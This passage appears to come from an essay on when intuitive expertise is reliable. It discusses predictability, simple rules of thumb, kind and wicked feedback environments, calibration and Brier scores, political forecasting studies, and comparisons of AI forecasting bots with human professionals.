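But the researcher has to test the formula on new cases, because a formula with many weights can fit a small sample closely by luck. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the psychology experts in their collection had an average accuracy of only 0.10 in tasks with a predictability of 0.80. Three of the four tasks were predictions of violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients, with 17 to 19 cues and only 33 to 40 cases. With that many cues and so few cases, the expected correlation would be around 0.7 even if every cue were pure noise. The true predictability of violence in these studies could therefore be far lower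 than 0.80, and the experts may have missed much less than the reported figures suggest.

When a formula fails on new cases, the environment may be unpredictable, or the researcher may have left out the right cue. A stronger argument for unpredictability comes from how the environment works. Stock prices are the clearest case, because if public information revealed which shares would rise, buyers would already have pushed up their prices. Similar reasoning suggests that crises in infections and burning buildings are predictable, because a physical process is under way before the crisis and is likely to produce early signs.

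Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This thought experiment is a good reason to doubt political forecasts over many decades, but little reason to doubt a forecast of next year's election. Any judgement of an environment's predictability must therefore specify a time span.

Researchers can also compare cases that look the same. If patients with nearly identical records have very different outcomes, neither people nor formulas can predict those outcomes well from the records alone. Somebody may later find a better cue, so the conclusion that an outcome is unpredictable is always more provisional than the conclusion that it is predictable.

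### Simple rules where prediction is weak

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that people can judge well in uncertain environments by using simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the information. On this view, low predictability is a reason to simplify, which intuition often does.

Their best-known rule is "take the best". Suppose someone has to say which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person first considers the most valid cue, perhaps whether a city is a national capital. If only one city is a capital, the person chooses it and stops. Otherwise, the person goes on to the next most valid cue. Another rule, called tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally.

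Such rules can beat a more elaborate formula for the same reason that the violence formulas looked better than they were. Someone who estimates many weights from a few noisy cases will build chance patterns in those cases into the formula, which will then do worse on new ones. Tallying avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate weights. Its advantage shrinks when there is plenty of data from a stable environment, because the estimated weights become reliable.

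The rule also has to suit the cues. The take-the-best rule works well when one cue outweighs all the others together. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and cannot overturn the first, so ignoring them loses little accuracy. Tallying suits cues that are about equally good. Using either rule where the other fits better discards useful information.

People also have to learn from experience which cue is best. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people did worst in the environments that suit the take-the-best rule. Accuracy averaged 0.51 where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones together, and 0.66 where all cues counted equally. They conclude that people need some expertise to correctly apply rules based on one or a few cues.

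People also may not use take the best very often. Scholten and colleagues cite experiments by Bröder in which more than half the participants used it when looking up cues had a cost, cues appeared one at a time and participants received feedback. In the other conditions, most participants weighed several cues.

Gigerenzer's case is strong as advice about which method to use when data are scarce, but much weaker as a defence of intuition in unpredictable environments. He writes in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* that good intuitions require experience and feedback and do not carry over between fields, so a tennis professional may have excellent intuitions about a forehand and poor ones about investing.

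A simple rule can also be the best method available and still not be very good. If the cues correlate with the outcome at only 0.2, a rule that uses them perfectly will pick the better of two options about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

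## How feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Strong, stable cues are of little use to someone whose feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth and colleagues classify what can go wrong by comparing the learning setting (L) with the target setting (T). In their example, a personnel manager uses a test to choose between job applicants. The manager has seen how past recruits' scores related to their work (L) and draws on this to predict how new applicants would perform (T).

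### Six ways the settings can match or differ

| Case | Relation between L and T | Hiring example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| B | They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| C | L is only part of T | The firm has never hired anyone who scored below 10, so the manager has never seen a low scorer at work | Wicked |
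| D | T is only part of L | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| E | They overlap in part, for systematic reasons | Recruits get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their work | Wicked |
| F | They have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with performance | Wicked |

More experience reduces random error but doesn't remove a systematic mismatch. In case B, a manager who hires another hundred people will have a better idea of how well the test predicts job performance. In case C, a manager who hires another hundred high scorers will still learn nothing about low scorers, who might have done the job just as well.

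Case E covers self-fulfilling predictions, including the typhoid doctor's. The mentors improve the recruits' work, and the manager credits the test.

A mismatch can come from the manager's own decisions or from outside changes. In the example for case D, the local university has lowered its admission standards, so its graduates no longer include highly qualified applicants. But change doesn't make an environment wicked if people can learn the pattern of change, as when a shopkeeper who has seen several Decembers prepares for the next one.

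People usually assume that the setting in which they learned something matches the one in which they apply it. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, trace many mistaken inferences to this assumption. The assumption takes little thought and is often good enough when a person needs only a rough answer. Correcting for a mismatch is also difficult, because someone who knows that cases are missing may be unable to work out what those cases would have shown.

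Comparing the setting where a person learned with the one where they made a mistake helps locate the cause. If the two settings match, the person must have used the information badly, but if they differ, even perfect reasoning from experience could give the wrong answer.

### How an employer without skill gets a good record

In 1978, Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explained how people can become confident in judgments with little or no accuracy. People rarely see what would have happened to the cases they rejected, and the cases they chose can turn out well for reasons unrelated to their judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarised the argument in a review of research on decisions.

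Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 60 of them would succeed in it without training. The employer has no skill at telling them apart and hires 20. On average, 12 of the 20 would succeed without training and eight would fail. The employer then trains all 20, and four of the eight succeed as a result. The employer sees 16 successes among 20 recruits, a rate of 80%.

The employer never sees the other 80 applicants at work, although 48 of them (60%) would have succeeded even without training. The recruits would have succeeded at the same rate without training, so choosing at random would have worked equally well.

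The employer's judgment therefore contributed nothing to the 80% success rate. An employer who hired 20 people, all from the 40 unsuitable applicants, would still see ten succeed if training again rescued half of them. With an easier job or better training, even that employer could have an impressive record.

People also tend to remember how often something happened and neglect how often it didn't. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which participants remembered outcomes as counts rather than proportions. An employer who thinks this way will remember 16 good recruits and may not compare them with the four who failed.

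Some tasks hide mistakes because almost any answer works. In an example from Hogarth's book, quoted by Commoncog, emergency doctors can treat many conditions with antibiotics. A patient may recover even if the doctor diagnosed the wrong infection, and the doctor will count the diagnosis as correct.

### The cost of finding out

Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They tip more, perhaps only because of the service. The waiter could test himself by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. If his judgment is good, though, the test will cost him tips. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would run such a test even if they understood the problem.

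The employer could fill five of the 20 places at random from the applicants he would otherwise reject. If his judgment were perfect, about two of the five would be unsuitable and training would bring one of them up to standard, so the test would add about one failed recruit, compared with none if he had no skill. Five people are too few to show whether his own choices do better than random ones, but several years of such hiring would be enough.

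Sometimes a decision removes the chance to test it. Wellock (2026), in *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, points out that an accountant misjudged by one firm can apply to another, whereas an Olympic sport often has a single national pathway. A rejected athlete may lose the coaching, funding and competitions needed to prove the selectors wrong. Selectors can have a lot of freedom in these decisions. Under the 2024 rules for the US women's Olympic gymnastics team, a committee used discretionary criteria to choose four of the five members.

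Wellock proposes that selectors record each decision to depart from objective criteria, so that others can later compare the selectors' forecasts with results. These records would help identify selectors whose chosen athletes disappoint. They would be much less informative about rejected athletes, since poor results without coaching don't show how those athletes would have done with it.

### Delayed feedback

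An employer may wait a year to learn whether a recruit was a good choice, and by then may have forgotten why the applicant seemed promising.

*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025) reports experiments on how delaying feedback affects learning. In one, about 85 people learned to sort items into categories. Some had to learn a rule that combined two conditions and could be put into words. Others had to weigh several features together in a way that is hard to put into words. In each group, some participants received feedback immediately and others later.

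Delaying feedback did far more harm when there was no simple rule to state. In that case, accuracy was 82% with immediate feedback and 70% with delayed feedback. When people could state the rule, the figures were 75% and 72%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is probably because people can keep an explicit rule in mind and check it when the answer arrives, but find it harder to hold on to an impression they can't describe.

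Intuition is harder to test than a stated reason because, by definition, people aren't aware of the evidence behind it. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience can test that reason a year later, but one who just had a bad feeling has less to test.

Delayed feedback probably does more harm than the experiment showed. The researchers excluded 11 people who had failed to learn, and nine of them had received delayed feedback. Six of those nine had been trying to learn the rule, so delay may harm explicit learning by more than the 3-point difference. The delays were also shorter than in most professions, where other events have time to influence the outcome.

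Writing down a judgment and the reasons for it keeps a record of what people would otherwise forget. Commoncog recommends this for decisions with distant results, and notes that it is more common among investors than in the general population. People still have to wait just as long for the outcome, so someone who makes few decisions a year will still learn slowly.

### Noisy feedback

Prompt and complete feedback can also mislead people when it varies by chance. A good decision sometimes turns out badly, and people who start with a wrong idea can take the bad result as confirmation of it.

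One common mistake is base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence about it. Suppose that 15 of every 100 projects succeed, and a test correctly predicts the outcome for 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. Then 12 of the 15 successes pass the test, but so do 17 of the 85 failures. A project that passes therefore has a 12 in 29 chance of succeeding, or about 41%. Many people would say 80%, because they consider only the test's accuracy.

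In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) studied whether feedback corrects base-rate neglect. Most participants in their main condition neglected the base rate at first, and they learned slowly and only in part, even over 200 rounds with feedback.

Noise alone would not explain the slow learning in the example above. In 200 rounds, about 58 projects would pass the test and 24 of those would succeed. Someone who believed the success rate was 80% would expect 46 successes, and would notice the gap if they kept count. But people who already think they know the answer have little reason to keep count, and each success seems to support their belief.

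Extra feedback helps if it makes the underlying relation easier to see. In many experiments, people predict an outcome from several unreliable cues. When the cues and outcomes were categories rather than quantities, telling people more than the outcome had often failed to help, and sometimes made their predictions worse. Three experiments in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* found that extra feedback could improve predictions if it helped people infer the direction of each cue, such as whether a symptom makes a disease more or less likely. This is consistent with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that information about the task was the most useful kind of feedback.

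### Feedback only on the chosen cases

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found that selective feedback did not impair performance, even though the hiring example suggests that people who see only the results of their own choices should learn badly.

In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), 64 people tried to pick profitable companies using four cues, such as the number of staff. The cues had weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half the companies were profitable. One group judged 120 companies and saw the result every time. The other group judged 240 but saw results only for the companies they picked. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

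The group with selective feedback had become more cautious. They picked 33% of the companies in the final test, while the group that had seen every result picked 52%. Elwin and colleagues' explanation is that when people never see how a case turned out, they remember it as having turned out the way they expected. Someone who rejected a company as unprofitable would then later treat it as an example of an unprofitable company.

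This caution can do little harm when the person has some skill, because most of the companies they reject really are unprofitable. Their mistakes are also mainly about borderline companies, which a less cautious person would often get wrong too. Suppose someone who picks half the companies is right about 77% of the time. If scores for good and bad companies follow bell curves of the same width, they would still be right about 74% of the time when picking only a third.

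The experiment's design also favoured the selective group, which judged twice as many companies and so probably saw almost as many results as the other group. Employers don't receive extra applicants to make up for the ones they don't hire.

Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation to show how the caution could develop. For example, a police officer might search anyone who seems suspicious enough. Finding that a person was innocent makes the officer a little less willing to search. Learning that a guilty person got away would make the officer more willing, but the officer never finds out. If the officer assumes that everyone left alone was innocent, the only corrections are towards fewer searches.

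The simulation reproduced the 33% figure with many combinations of skill and confidence, so it shows that the explanation could be right but not how confident the real participants were. It also left out the possibility that people sometimes search at random to test themselves.

### When selective feedback does harm

The harm depends partly on what share of cases are good. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, ran a similar experiment in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were good. Participants who received feedback only after accepting a case did somewhat worse than those who always received it, but the difference was small after 300 trials.

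When half or more of the cases were good, participants with selective feedback accepted too few. When only 20% were good, they eventually accepted about as many as the other participants, but took longer to reach that level. This is consistent with people assuming that their rejections are correct, which is nearly true when most cases are bad.

The assumption fails badly for the employer with no skill. If he remembers all 80 people he rejected as unsuitable, he is wrong about 48 of them. He sees 16 successes and may conclude that only 16 of the 100 applicants could do the job and that he was skilled enough to find them all.

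The employer differs from the participants who picked companies in two ways. The participants had good cues, so what they learned from the companies they picked also applied to those they rejected. And picking a company did not make it more profitable, whereas the employer trained the people he hired. Selective feedback is therefore most dangerous when a judge has little skill to begin with, or when being chosen changes the outcome.

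The measure of performance matters too. A 3-point loss in accuracy is minor if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if the mistakes are good applicants turned away or patients sent home with a treatable disease.

### Survivors

People who reject a case at least know that they rejected it, but when something else has removed the failures, people may not realise that any are missing.

Failed restaurants close, so someone looking at a town's restaurants sees mostly those that survived. If 100 opened five years ago and 30 remain, all 30 may be doing well, but a new owner who expects similar success is overlooking the other 70. Hogarth and colleagues give a similar example from finance. Investment companies drop funds that perform badly, so the average past return of the remaining funds overstates how well the companies' funds have done overall.

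Studying only successes also makes it hard to find their causes. A journalist might discover that most successful companies took bold risks. This is weak evidence that the risks caused their success if most failed companies took equally bold risks, and the journalist cannot know whether they did without studying the failed companies too.

Experiments in *Human Rationality*, a thesis on how people learn from incomplete information, suggest that whether people overestimate or underestimate how common good cases are depends on why outcomes are missing. People underestimated when their own choices hid the outcomes, and were more likely to overestimate when the environment hid them. The thesis warns that such overestimates could encourage risky behaviour where someone publicises successes and withholds failures.

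Outcomes can also be cut off at a limit. Suppose a bakery bakes 50 loaves a day, and customers want 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 loaves on five successive days. It sells 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50, an average of 44, although average demand is 50. A baker who plans by past sales will bake too little. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager with the same problem, who notices when employees fall short but not how much more they could have done when they finish their work.

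### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold. Jerker Denrell and James March named the "hot stove effect" after this remark in 2001. After one bad result, a person avoids an option and so never finds out that the result was unusual.

Suppose 100 managers try a new way of working that gives good results in 60% of months, compared with 50% for the old one. In the first month, 40 of them get bad results. If they all go back to the old way, they will keep believing the new one fails. The other 60 overrate it at first, but they keep using it and correct their opinion as they see more results.

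The errors that last are therefore mostly pessimistic, even though more managers began by overrating the new way than by underrating it. *Human Rationality* reports the same kind of pessimism in experiments when people's own choices limited what they saw. According to the thesis, this may help explain why people cling to familiar options and cautious beliefs.

Trying the option again would correct the mistake, but it isn't always worth the risk. A manager can tolerate another bad month, but someone who has had a severe allergic reaction should avoid the suspected food, even without being sure it was to blame, at least until a doctor can test it safely.

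### Two meanings of "wicked"

Most of these faults fit the 2015 article's definition of a wicked environment, but noise does not. An environment with random error can still be kind, however little anyone can predict. In roulette, an extreme example, past spins are a fair sample of future spins and the player sees every result immediately, but experience does not help predict the next number. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may predict less well in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones.

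Popular use of "wicked" is broader. In *Range*, David Epstein lists unclear rules, patterns that may not repeat, and delayed or inaccurate feedback among the features of a wicked field. Many readers have concluded from this that any irregular field is wicked. *The Experience Heuristic* (Grüning and Krueger, 2021) defines kind environments differently, as those that give swift, accurate and inexpensive feedback.

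Commoncog uses the term "ill-structured" to separate irregularity from bad feedback. A field is ill-structured if cases with the same name differ greatly from one another. In software engineering, for example, the time needed to build a new feature depends on the state of the code, the difficulty of the work and what the team knows, so past features are an imperfect guide. But a team that records each estimate and the time actually taken can still get accurate feedback. In contrast, arithmetic is highly regular, but pupils whose teacher never returns their homework will not learn from their mistakes.

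The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In an irregular or noisy field, people need more cases, better records or a formula to combine them, and they may have to accept that their forecasts will often be wrong. Better feedback would not help the roulette player, for example. If the feedback is misleading, people need to see different outcomes, because more experience would only make someone like the employer in the hiring example more confident.

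A kind environment is necessary for accurate intuition but not sufficient. Roulette gives players immediate and accurate feedback, yet they can't learn to predict the next spin. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of high validity excludes such cases because it requires cues that reliably predict outcomes. Someone who calls a profession "wicked" should say whether its outcomes are hard to predict or whether its members are learning the wrong lesson from them.

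### Simulated experience

If experience misleads people because they see the wrong cases, one remedy is to show them the right ones. Hogarth and Soyer did this in 2011 with what they call simulated experience. Participants faced probability problems that people usually get wrong, but could watch a simulation produce one outcome after another instead of relying on a description. Hogarth and colleagues report that the participants' answers became quite accurate and that the participants were confident in them.

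For the project test above, a simulation could generate only projects that pass and show whether each one succeeds. After 100 projects, the user would have seen about 41 successes. The user doesn't need a formula, or even need to know that base rates matter.

This result seems to conflict with the slow learning that Esponda and colleagues observed over 200 rounds. The difference may arise because a simulation can present the relevant cases in quick succession, while ordinary feedback mixes them with others, so people have to sort and count the cases themselves. But the tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these results alone which feature was responsible.

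Researchers have also used simulations to help people understand investment risks and climate change. The method suits problems where the probabilities are known but hard to grasp.

Simulation is much less useful where nobody knows the probabilities. A programmer who wanted to simulate the employer's decisions would have to specify how the rejected applicants would have performed, which the employer doesn't know. If the programmer guessed wrong, the simulation would itself be a wicked environment. Users would see plenty of clear, immediate outcomes and become confident in a false conclusion.

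Grüning and Krueger complain more broadly that *The Myth of Experience*, Soyer and Hogarth's 2020 book, offers little guidance on how to make wicked environments kind, which they consider a hard task. Hogarth's earlier book does at least suggest what to check. Commoncog lists his questions, including whether people really know their own track record, whether their actions could have influenced the results, and how much was luck. The employer could test his own influence by comparing recruits who received training with similar recruits who didn't. To learn about the people he rejects, he would still have to hire some of them.

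## When confidence tracks accuracy: weather and political forecasters

People who have learned a false lesson from experience usually feel as sure as people who have learned a true one. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, even if the evidence is poor.

Pieces of evidence can agree just because they come from the same source. Suppose three people write glowing references for a job applicant, and all three repeat a story they heard from her. An employer who reads all three letters will feel surer than one who reads a single letter, although the story is no better supported. Kahneman and Klein add that people with this kind of confidence speak more assertively, so others believe them more than they should.

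### The illusion of validity

When Kahneman assessed future officers for the Israeli army, one test required eight strangers to get a telephone pole over a high wall without letting it touch the wall or the ground. If it did, they had to start again. In the autobiography he wrote after winning the Nobel prize, he recalled that the candidates' characters seemed to show clearly under the strain. Some men took charge, others sulked or gave up, and the assessors felt they could see who would lead soldiers well in battle.

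Every month or so, the officer school sent the assessors discouraging figures about their forecasts. This feedback was accurate, but it could not improve the forecasts much if watching candidates at a wall for an hour gives few valid cues to how they will perform as officers. The assessors stayed confident, perhaps because the figures were averages, while their impressions were of particular people.

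The army had asked the assessors who would lead in war, but they answered the easier question of who was leading at the wall, which they could see. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading.

That guess is too high, because early reading is only weakly related to later grades. If the correlation were 0.3, children who just made the top 2% for early reading would on average get grades that just made the top 27%. The better guess feels wrong because it doesn't match the one thing people know about Julie.

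People also accept answers without checking them, even when checking is easy. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got this wrong, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

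### More information, more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether people who learn more about a case become more accurate or only more confident. His 32 judges, eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students, read the history of a real young man in four instalments. The first was a few lines about his background, and the others covered his childhood, his student years, and his time in the army and afterwards.

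After each instalment the judges answered the same 25 questions about his attitudes and behaviour. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would give 20% correct. The judges also estimated the chance that each answer was right.

Between the start and the end, the share of questions the judges got right rose from 26% to 28%, while the share they thought they had got right rose from 33% to 53%. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

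Oskamp used only one case, and a different person might have been easier to judge. But Paul Slovic got a similar result in 1973 with eight people who picked horses professionally or as a serious hobby. They became more confident but no more accurate as he increased the number of facts about each horse from five to 40. People can easily fit new details into a story they have already formed, and each detail that fits makes the story feel truer.

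### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast can't show whether someone is too confident. If a forecaster says rain is 70% likely and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been reasonable. But over 100 such forecasts, it should rain on about 70 days. A forecaster who passes this test at every level of confidence is well calibrated.

Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and all three are among the five days that begin cloudy. Three forecasters give these chances of rain:

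| Forecaster | Cloudy days (rain on 3 of 5) | Clear days (rain on 0 of 5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Bob | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Carol | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. To calculate it, count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, subtract the outcome from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all the days. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. (Some researchers also add the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the score.)

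Bob's errors are 0.4 on the three wet days, 0.6 on the two cloudy days that stayed dry, and zero on the clear days. Their squares add up to 1.2, which gives a score of 0.12 over ten days.

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she knows only how often it rains. Bob is also perfectly calibrated, and he can tell days when rain is likely from days when it is not. Carol separates the days just as well as Bob does, but she is certain about all of them. Her two mistakes worsen her score so much that it is hardly better than Ann's.

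The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain of rain.

### What weather forecasters learn from each day

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported on American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable". A 1981 review of calibration research, whose summary appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), also described weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had years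 of practice at giving probabilities. People answering difficult general-knowledge questions, however, tend to be overconfident.

Weather forecasters get feedback with almost none of the faults that mislead employers. An American rain forecast usually refers to a definite event, such as at least a hundredth of an inch of water in the official gauge. By the end of the day the gauge shows whether that happened, regardless of what the forecaster predicted, and the forecast has no effect on the weather.

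Cases also build up quickly. Someone who makes one forecast a day for three years makes almost 1,100. If these were spread evenly over the eleven steps from 0% to 100%, the forecaster would have about 100 results for each step, enough to reveal, for example, that it rained on only 60% of the days given an 80% chance of rain.

Weather forecasters see the output of weather models before they decide, so their accuracy comes partly from calculation and not from intuition alone. It also depends on how far ahead they forecast. In the mid-2000s, The Weather Channel's forecasts were fairly well calibrated up to about three days ahead and less reliable after that, partly because of its own policies, such as avoiding a forecast of 50%.

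### Hail and tornadoes

Forecasters do worse with hail, as their weaker correlations in the lens model studies suggest. One likely reason is that they see few cases. If hail falls in a forecaster's area on two days a year, the forecaster gets only 20 examples in ten years, compared with perhaps 1,000 rainy days. Hail can also hit one village and miss the next, so the forecaster may never hear about some of it.

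Rare events also make poor forecasts look good. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts had been correct. He got 2,708 of 2,803 right, or 96.6%. But there were only 51 tornadoes, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley did have some skill. He was right in 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, even though tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all cases. A simple count of correct forecasts doesn't show this skill or his 72 false alarms, and a forecaster who relied on that count for feedback would learn never to forecast a tornado.

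### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began a similar test of political experts in the 1980s. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected nearly 30,000 predictions over about 20 years. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* (Wilson and Kiely, 2023) summarises the result for sports coaches, who also tend to assume that experience brings good judgment.

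Most questions had three possible outcomes. For example, a country's economic growth might stay about the same, speed up or slow down. The experts gave a probability for each, so Tetlock could score them much like weather forecasters.

The experts were overconfident, and on average they were about as accurate as "a dart-throwing chimpanzee" that gave each of three possible futures an equal chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better, and more elaborate statistical models did better still.

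Kahneman and Klein's comparison with newspaper readers is a little harsh. The amateurs who matched Tetlock's specialists were mostly experts in other subjects, and the specialists clearly beat students who had read only short briefings. Some knowledge improved forecasts, but additional knowledge soon stopped helping.

The experts also differed in accuracy, which Tetlock could partly explain by how they thought. He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. Foxes forecast better, although they still fell short of the statistical models. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. An expert with one big theory can use extra knowledge to find more support for it, much as Oskamp's judges did with extra pages. The experts whom journalists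 consulted most were more overconfident than the others.

When their predictions failed, the experts said that the event had almost happened, that it would happen later, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Some of these explanations may have been true, but an expert who accepts all of them will never count a forecast as wrong. Weather forecasters can't explain away a failed forecast of rain like this, because the rain gauge shows whether it rained.

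### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's later work showed that people can forecast politics much better under other conditions. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, paid for a forecasting tournament between university groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won in all four years with volunteer forecasters (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

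The questions had deadlines and clear answers, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. Forecasters gave probabilities and could change them as often as they liked. They received feedback soon after an event was settled, and the organisers ranked them by Brier score.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure what improved their forecasts. Short online training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate in each year. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. For example, a forecaster estimating whether a president will lose office within six months might find that comparable leaders did so in one out of ten six-month periods, and start from 10% before considering the latest news.

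Forecasters in online teams of 10 to 15 people also did better than those who worked alone. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them "superforecasters". People who had reached the top by luck should have dropped back the next year. Wilson and Kiely report that the project's accuracy and calibration instead improved over time, which suggests real skill. But superforecasters also had better teammates from then on, so their later results do not measure individual talent alone.

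The project also improved accuracy by combining forecasts. Averaging cancels some of the errors, but it can leave the group too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each have a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say about 84%, provided the two don't seem to overlap. The project therefore moved the group's average further from 50%. It made the largest adjustments when forecasters worked separately, and none for superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew.

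More than half the improvement from training and teams came from reducing noise, the random variation in people's judgments. Mellers and colleagues had expected training to work by reducing biases and teams by sharing information. The admissions officer in the lens model example made a similar gain by treating like files alike.

The volunteers worked in much kinder conditions than Tetlock's experts, with frequent questions, clear outcomes and scoring that made errors hard to explain away. They also researched, calculated and argued. The project is therefore good evidence that people can learn to forecast political events, but much weaker evidence for trusting a political commentator's immediate hunch.

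### How far ahead people can forecast politics

Kahneman and Klein wrote that long-term political forecasts are, to a good approximation, made in an environment of zero validity. The Good Judgment Project showed that this does not extend to short-term forecasts, but it did not refute the claim, because most of its questions were settled within months. Tetlock put the limit at a few years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he said that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study had declined towards chance at about five years.

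Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared their forecasts with those of Polymarket, a betting market whose prices can serve as probabilities, in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Both sets of forecasts were from the day before the American elections in November. Over 16 races, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska.

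Both scores are far better than guessing, but the comparison between them is weak. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If he had lost, most of the superforecasters' lead would have disappeared.

How far ahead experts can forecast politics also depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues revisited forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Building a bomb takes years of visible effort, which may give forecasters valid cues that they don't get before a country suddenly breaks up. "Zero validity" therefore describes many long-range political questions, but not all of them.

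Good calibration over long periods would not show that anyone can predict events five years ahead, because forecasters can achieve it as Ann did, by giving the average every time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, some settled within hours and others after years. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some consequential areas were consistently too high or too low. To find out whether anyone can predict five years ahead, researchers would have to score the five-year questions separately and compare the result with the score from always giving the average.

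### AI systems on the same kind of question

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, with the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap that chance alone would easily produce (p = 0.935).

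The points measure how well each team's probabilities matched what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the right answer 50% when the other team gives it 41%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50% when the other team gives it 49.9%. Individually, four of the ten human professionals still beat every bot.

Two teams would tie if both were guessing, so a tie does not show how predictable the questions were. The gap between stronger and weaker forecasters is better evidence. In the same season, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. If the questions had been unpredictable, skill would have brought little advantage, because any sensible forecaster could have kept up by giving the average. Some weak bots may have done worse than that through overconfidence, so the 12-point gap may overstate how predictable the questions were. But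 the best bots' rapid improvement since 2025 suggests that earlier ones were missing usable cues.

The result applies to short-range forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring season, in which the teams shared 99 scored questions and learned all the answers within about five months. One question asked for the average American petrol price in April. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such short-range questions limit what anyone can conclude about AI forecasters. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the objection is sound. It applies equally to the human professionals, whose five-year forecasts the contest doesn't test.

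Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points to harder kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened under the other, just as the employer never sees rejected applicants at work. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions that begin with "if". Its researchers are now testing forecasts of cause and effect with a strategy game, which they can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

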